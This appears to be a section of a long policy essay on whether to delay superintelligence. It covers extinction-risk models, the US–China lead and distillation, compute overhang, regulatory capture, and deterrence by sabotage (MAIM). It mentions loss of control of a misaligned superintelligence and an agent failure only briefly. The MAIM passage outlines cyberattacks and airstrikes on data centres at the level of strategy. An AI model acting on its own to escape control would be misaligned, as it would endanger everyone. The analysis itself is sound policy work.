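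Even if future generations count, millions of years is too long to wait, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. In a 2021 model, Damon Binder weighs this danger against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, superintelligence would end those threats, and safety work cuts the remaining AI risk by 10% a year. The best time to launch is when another year of work would remove only about as much risk as the other threats add. That happens when AI risk is down to about 1%, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best delay in Bostrom's basic person-affecting model is eight months.

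In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found, to his surprise, that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. Company leaders and politicians who mainly want to prolong their own lives would therefore launch too early by the standards of anyone who cares about later generations, even if everyone agreed on the risk.

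### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. According to the summary in Bostrom's paper, Charles Jones (2024) studied a planner who can run AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant risk of extinction each year, and who has to choose when to stop running it. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

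A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times their annual income. The planner multiplies the chance of survival by how well off the survivors are when AI stops, and picks the stopping date that gives the highest result. It is worth continuing as long as

growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life, in years of income

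At first the right-hand side is 1% × 6 = 6%, so 10% growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of income, because the right-hand side has then reached 10%. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. If income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

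| γ | Years before stopping | Income multiplies by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times as rich when γ is 1, but stops after less than five years when γ is 2. Economists commonly use both values, so people who reasonably disagree about the value of money can end up either enthusiastic about AI or very cautious.

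Jones also found that the planner accepts much more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes. More income adds little to the life of someone already rich, but another healthy decade may still add a lot. Greater wealth alone is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction. The prospect of much longer lives is a stronger reason, which is why Bostrom's results depend so much on medicine.

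The income lost through delay can still be large. If AI would raise growth from 3% to 10% a year, starting a year later leaves incomes about 6% lower at every later date. At today's incomes and with a γ of 1, losing that 6% is about as bad as an extra 1.1 percentage points of extinction risk, which is more than the 0.76 points for lives. This figure falls as people get richer, and falls faster when γ is higher. It also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Poor people would benefit most from higher incomes, but the money might not reach them.

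Other economic work suggests that growth can pay for safety. Rich societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might therefore improve long-run chances of survival by shortening the period when humanity can afford doomsday technologies but not protection from them. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, which might arrive before the extra wealth has paid for much protection.

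### What AI below superintelligence could provide

The calculations so far assume that nothing improves during the wait. Supporters of delay reply that people could have most of the benefits while they wait, because AI below superintelligence would keep spreading through medicine and industry. Plan A is the most optimistic version of this argument, with very fast economic growth under a limit on AI capability that rises to expert level.

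The share of the benefits that a ceiling would preserve depends on what people value. Suppose the economy would grow by 3% a year without advanced AI, 10% under a ceiling and 30% with superintelligence. After ten years it would be 1.3, 2.6 or 14 times its present size. The ceiling would provide only 10% of the extra income that superintelligence could. It would provide a larger share of the gain in well-being, 28% if γ is 1 and 53% if γ is 2, because the first doubling of income helps people most. With these invented figures, a ceiling would preserve "most of the benefits" only for fairly cautious people. The lost income would also be temporary, since superintelligence would arrive at the end of the delay.

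The people who predict growth under Plan A also recommend the plan, and no economy has yet used expert-level AI. Businesses would have to reorganise quickly to achieve that growth, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take decades. The plan also begins with a halt in development, so anyone who would have benefited from the next models has to wait. If businesses adopt AI slowly, however, superintelligence would also take a long time to raise incomes, so delaying it would cost less in lost income.

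Medicine matters more, because deaths during the delay are permanent. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines his "country of geniuses" compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Plan A's ceiling would allow AI at roughly this level, with large numbers of systems that each match an outstanding scientist. If such systems can do what Amodei hopes, much of the medical benefit doesn't require superintelligence.

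Even a partial success would reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If AI under a ceiling prevented a quarter of all deaths, a year's delay would lose at most 47 million lives, and the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify it would fall from 0.76 to 0.57 percentage points. In an extreme case, Bostrom supposes that the yearly risk of death falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI arrives, before anyone deploys it fully. The best pause in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50% then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a starting risk of 80% and a discount rate of 1.5%, it is 22 years.

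Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face many of the same obstacles. If every treatment took ten years to reach patients regardless, a year's delay would still make each one a year late, and would cause as many deaths as if treatments reached patients immediately. But governments can use the delay to speed up trials, build factories and train doctors, so that later discoveries reach patients sooner. The 62 million deaths each year also include millions of young children who die from infections and other conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat.

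In his main results, Bostrom gives almost no weight to the possibility that medicine makes great progress without superintelligence. He treats this possibility as a variation on the model and does not estimate its probability. A higher probability would lengthen the recommended waits, especially for people young enough to benefit from slower medical progress.

All these benefits depend on where the ceiling is set. MIRI's draft treaty would keep new training runs far below GPT-4's scale. Doctors and scientists would still find new uses for existing models, but they would go without most of what Amodei's "country of geniuses" might discover.

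## Could delay make matters worse?

Every estimate of a delay's value assumes that the danger falls while people wait. Critics give several reasons it might rise instead. A country that slows down could let a rival build superintelligence first, and chips that pile up during a pause could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Limits could protect the leading companies, and enforcing those limits could lead to war. A government could also use up its political support for a pause before the most dangerous period begins.

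### How far ahead is the United States?

President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up, InfoCom reports. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That May, when The New York Times asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know. He worried that China would carry on and Americans would end up under the power of Chinese AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

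Several organisations have measured the gap. Epoch AI compares models on its general capability index. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports on a test of a leading Chinese model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body. The Decoder gives a British government estimate of the gap on cyberattack tasks for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

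| Comparison | Gap behind the best American models |
|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 (Digital Watch) | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, behind closed models |
| Open-weight models on cyberattack tasks (The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

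These figures may understate the lead, because they are mostly based on public release dates, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a very different figure for the gap, 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). In March the top American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers, and the top Chinese model scored 1,464. The difference is 2.7% of the lower score, but the scale has no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If the scores work like chess ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. A model can also score almost as well as its rival on Arena and still be much worse at research tasks that take a week.

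The gap between American and Chinese models also changes quickly. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). By late November the best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies have lost access to rented chips and find American models harder to copy.

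### How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that a government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if it did. The gap would probably shrink by less than the length of the slowdown, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. According to the article, Chinese developers who rely on copying may briefly improve faster than American ones but cannot overtake them.

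ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new abilities to copy.

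A rough calculation can estimate how much of the American lead a strict limit might erase. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months and every doubling is worth the same, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cut research compute by about two doublings, which would shorten the lead by nearly seven months. American companies would still lead by about six months if they stopped all distillation of their models. If Chinese companies kept gaining six and a half months from distillation, the lead would disappear. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown of this kind to erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

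The United States could also try to extend its lead. Anthropic claims that enforcing export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. There are early signs that such measures work. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks chips. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects them to find workarounds.

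The effect is less certain over a longer period. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese chips made by Huawei. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons is that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make Claude hard to surpass. American companies that cut off distillation could therefore widen their lead now but face more independent rivals later. A tougher technology policy may also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

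Nobody seems to have decided how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing. The argument would be more convincing if its supporters named a lead at which they would accept a slowdown.

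Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw different conclusions from the short American lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he treats the lead as the limit on how much democracies can slow down alone. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a much longer slowdown than the lead allows, so they think an agreement with China is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

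The choice also depends on how bad it would be for China to finish first. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a slowdown cut the risk of catastrophe from an American superintelligence from 20% to 12%, but raised the chance of China finishing first from 10% to 30%. If a Chinese superintelligence carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, the slowdown would cut the overall risk from 20.5% to 15.9%. For someone who considered any Chinese victory a catastrophe, the risk would rise from 28% to 38.4%. People who agree about alignment can therefore still disagree about slowing down. Which country finishes first also matters less if nobody can control the winning system, because a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous to everyone.

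The same problem exists between companies. Martin describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would slow down only if it were sure the others wouldn't take advantage. While Anthropic was postponing its training run, Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If only the more careful companies slow down, the less careful ones will gain influence over how superintelligence is built. This is a good argument for a law that applies to every company, but a weaker argument against slowing down at all.

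### Chips and methods that pile up

Compute overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the number of chips available for the largest training run doubles every year, and better methods triple what each chip can achieve. Effective compute then grows sixfold each year. If a government banned large training runs for two years but left chip factories and researchers alone, developers would have 36 times as much effective compute when the ban ended.

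The first new model developers built after a ban would be about as capable as the one they would have built by then anyway, so the ban would not delay superintelligence. It would also remove the models in between, which safety researchers could have studied and the public could have got used to.

The jump is smaller if the pause also slows the growth of chips and methods. If effective compute normally multiplies by *G* each year but only by *g* during a pause of *P* years, the delay that remains afterwards is

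*P* × (1 − ln *g* / ln *G*)

The table applies this to a two-year pause. In the second row, methods improve 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. In the third row, the stock of chips also stops growing.

| What the pause limits | Yearly growth in effective compute during the pause | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6-fold | 36-fold | None |
| Training runs and research on methods | 3-fold | 9-fold | 9 months |
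| Training runs, research and chip supply | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 19 months |

Since effective compute normally grows sixfold in a year, the last jump is equal to less than six months of ordinary progress.

A government could also raise its limit gradually instead of removing it all at once. That would prevent the jump for everyone who obeyed, but the spare chips would still exist, and a company or country that broke the rules could make the whole 36-fold jump. A gradual release therefore depends on inspections, and the temptation to cheat grows with the stock of unused chips. A limit on research compute has a similar weakness, because a company could have four times as many chips for research if the 15% cap suddenly ended.

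The best-known early argument that delay could make matters worse is *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published in September 2023 by Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. She argued that alignment researchers learn by testing methods on real models and correcting their mistakes, and that a pause would take away the most useful models to test. She expected chips and algorithms to keep improving during a pause, so that progress afterward would be faster and leave less time for corrections. She also expected developers to move to countries that had not paused.

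No government tried a pause, so nobody knows whether Belrose was right that capabilities would jump when it ended. Amodei's case for slowing down now instead of in 2023 also depends on learning from real models. Belrose was optimistic about alignment too. OpenAI's trouble with its agents in 2026 is some evidence against that optimism, but it also shows how much researchers can learn from a real failure.

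Indirect evidence from Chinese companies, which are short of chips, suggests that limiting chips also slows the improvement of methods. These companies have made some important discoveries about efficiency, but ChinaTalk argues that American companies have made far more innovations, partly because companies with more chips can run more experiments. If scarcity made researchers find better methods much faster, Chinese companies should have overtaken American ones in software. The lower rows of the table therefore seem more realistic for a pause that covers chips.

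### Rules that protect the leaders

Critics accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve its own interests, after Amodei published his outline for a law on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* adds that the company owes more than $100 billion for compute and data centres, and that Amodei renewed his call just as Google's new models were challenging Claude.

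Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, makes the most specific accusation. He says Anthropic is lobbying for a bill that would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest models use about 100 times as many (10²⁷), according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks thinks a start-up that adapted a free model of that size might have to follow all the same rules as Anthropic.

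Sacks's objection to the threshold is reasonable. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about seven million hours to do 10²⁵ calculations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Doing 10²⁷ calculations would cost about $1.4 billion. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more small companies. Legislators can fix this without giving up the rest of the bill. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

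Earlier regulation has sometimes protected large companies from competition. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of that market grew relative to smaller competitors. In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between major cities, and from 1950 to 1974 it rejected all 79 applications from new companies. Congress later abolished the board but kept the separate agency that enforces aircraft safety. A law that sets safety standards for AI developers is therefore less likely to protect the leading companies than one that allows only a few companies to operate, though compliance costs can favour large companies under either.

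Critics have also questioned who would do the checking. Hot Air claims that the outside auditors Amodei wants would have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing and paying the auditors itself, and by refusing any with a financial interest in an AI company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was worried about AI but not worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares. He also argues there that bank supervisors have influence only because governments can punish banks. Amodei's November outline partly answers the point about punishment, because it would let the government block dangerous models.

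A company's commercial interest is a good reason to scrutinize its proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. Opponents have interests too: Sacks is a technology investor, and Brivael Le Pogam, who called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", co-founded an AI video company. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check that claim. A better test is whether a rule would hold back Anthropic itself. A waiting period would, because it applies to companies that build significantly more capable models, whereas a large fixed cost for paperwork would mainly hurt smaller rivals.

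In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to hold companies liable for harm instead of requiring approval. Liability would be harder for incumbents to capture than an approval process, but compensation cannot repair an irreversible loss of control. Amodei wants both approval and liability. Under his outline, companies would remain liable even if they followed the new rules, and states could set stricter rules.

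Enforcement could be dangerous. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. A president who controlled such an agency might block a critic's company and approve a friend's. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Courts could review each decision, and legislators could require more than one body to approve an exemption. These protections take time, which is another reason to write standby powers before an emergency.

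### Delay by threat of sabotage

States might also hold one another back without a treaty. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Miotti, they expect states to consider attacking a rival that is close to superintelligence. They add that states would also fear a rival's project failing, because a loss of control could harm everyone.

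Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would first spy on the project. It could then secretly damage training runs, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the site. If every state expected this response, none would gain by trying to seize control of the technology. They think states already have many of the means to respond this way. To make the threat more stable, they recommend agreeing on what each step would mean, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening domestic chip production.

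If the threat worked, it would delay superintelligence for as long as rivals could detect a serious attempt and stop it, even if they didn't trust each other. But spies would need to tell an attempt at dominance from ordinary commercial research, which may use the same chips in the same buildings. They would also need to do so in time, and an intelligence explosion might give even the company involved only a couple of months of warning. A state that expected an attack could also weaken the threat by spreading its work across many hidden sites. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. This would help with detection, but states would still have to decide which research justifies an attack.

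Two attacks on nuclear programmes suggest how attacking a rival's AI projects could turn out. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may have made the danger worse, because Iraq then put much more effort into the secret weapons programme that inspectors found in 1991. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, gained some time by destroying about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It did not cause a war, but Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. In both cases the attackers faced a much weaker country, whereas China and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons.

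MAIM is therefore a form of delay that could lead to war if a state misjudged a rival's project or its willingness to retaliate. A treaty has a similar risk, because its members must decide what to do about a country that breaks the rules. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Unlike MAIM, a treaty can define forbidden work in advance, give the accused country a chance to explain and offer it something in return for stopping. The threat of sabotage may still help bring about a treaty, since a state that cannot safely win the race has more reason to negotiate an end to it.

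### Pausing too early

A pause needs political support, which could run out. Suppose a government halted AI development in 2027 and nothing went wrong. Companies would complain about lost income, and voters might decide that the warnings had been false. If dangerous models became possible in 2031, the government might be unable to pause again. It would have used its best chance to pause when researchers could learn relatively little about superintelligence from the available models.

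False alarms can damage trust. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The epidemic never came, some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme. But delaying action for fear of exhausting public patience can also be disastrous. Early in the Covid pandemic, some British officials worried that people would tire of restrictions if they began too soon. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that this idea had no basis in behavioural science. According to modelling the Inquiry cited, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

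The growth of AI capability is harder to observe than the spread of a pandemic, in which officials can count cases every day and correct a mistake within weeks. If the first serious loss of control were permanent, a late pause would be useless. However, public concern about AI can recover. The unsuccessful call for a pause in 2023 did not prevent much wider support for slowing down after the Hugging Face attack in 2026. This is only weak evidence about a real pause, because nobody lost income as a result of the 2023 call.

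Suppose a government can manage only one pause, and must choose between pausing now and waiting until AI is near the dangerous level. A month of pause near that level might be worth three times as much as a month now, because researchers could study more relevant models. On that estimate, if the government is certain it could pause now, it should wait only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of recognising the right moment and acting on it. With a 25% chance, the later pause is worth three-quarters as much as the early one on average, and with a 60% chance it is worth 1.8 times as much.

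Governments can gather evidence about both numbers. If safety teams have finished most of the useful tests on existing models and are waiting for stronger ones, a pause would probably be early. It is less likely to be early if they still have a long list of unsolved problems they can already study, or if faults increase with each generation of models. The chance of acting later depends on whether regulators can see progress inside companies, whether a standby law exists, and whether rivals and hidden chips are likely to make a later pause impossible.

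Short pauses can also test whether a longer one would work. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice. Regulators could check whether a company kept a new model out of its research during the wait, and how much work it moved elsewhere. If they could not enforce a two-week wait in a calm period, they would have little reason to count on a much longer pause in an emergency.
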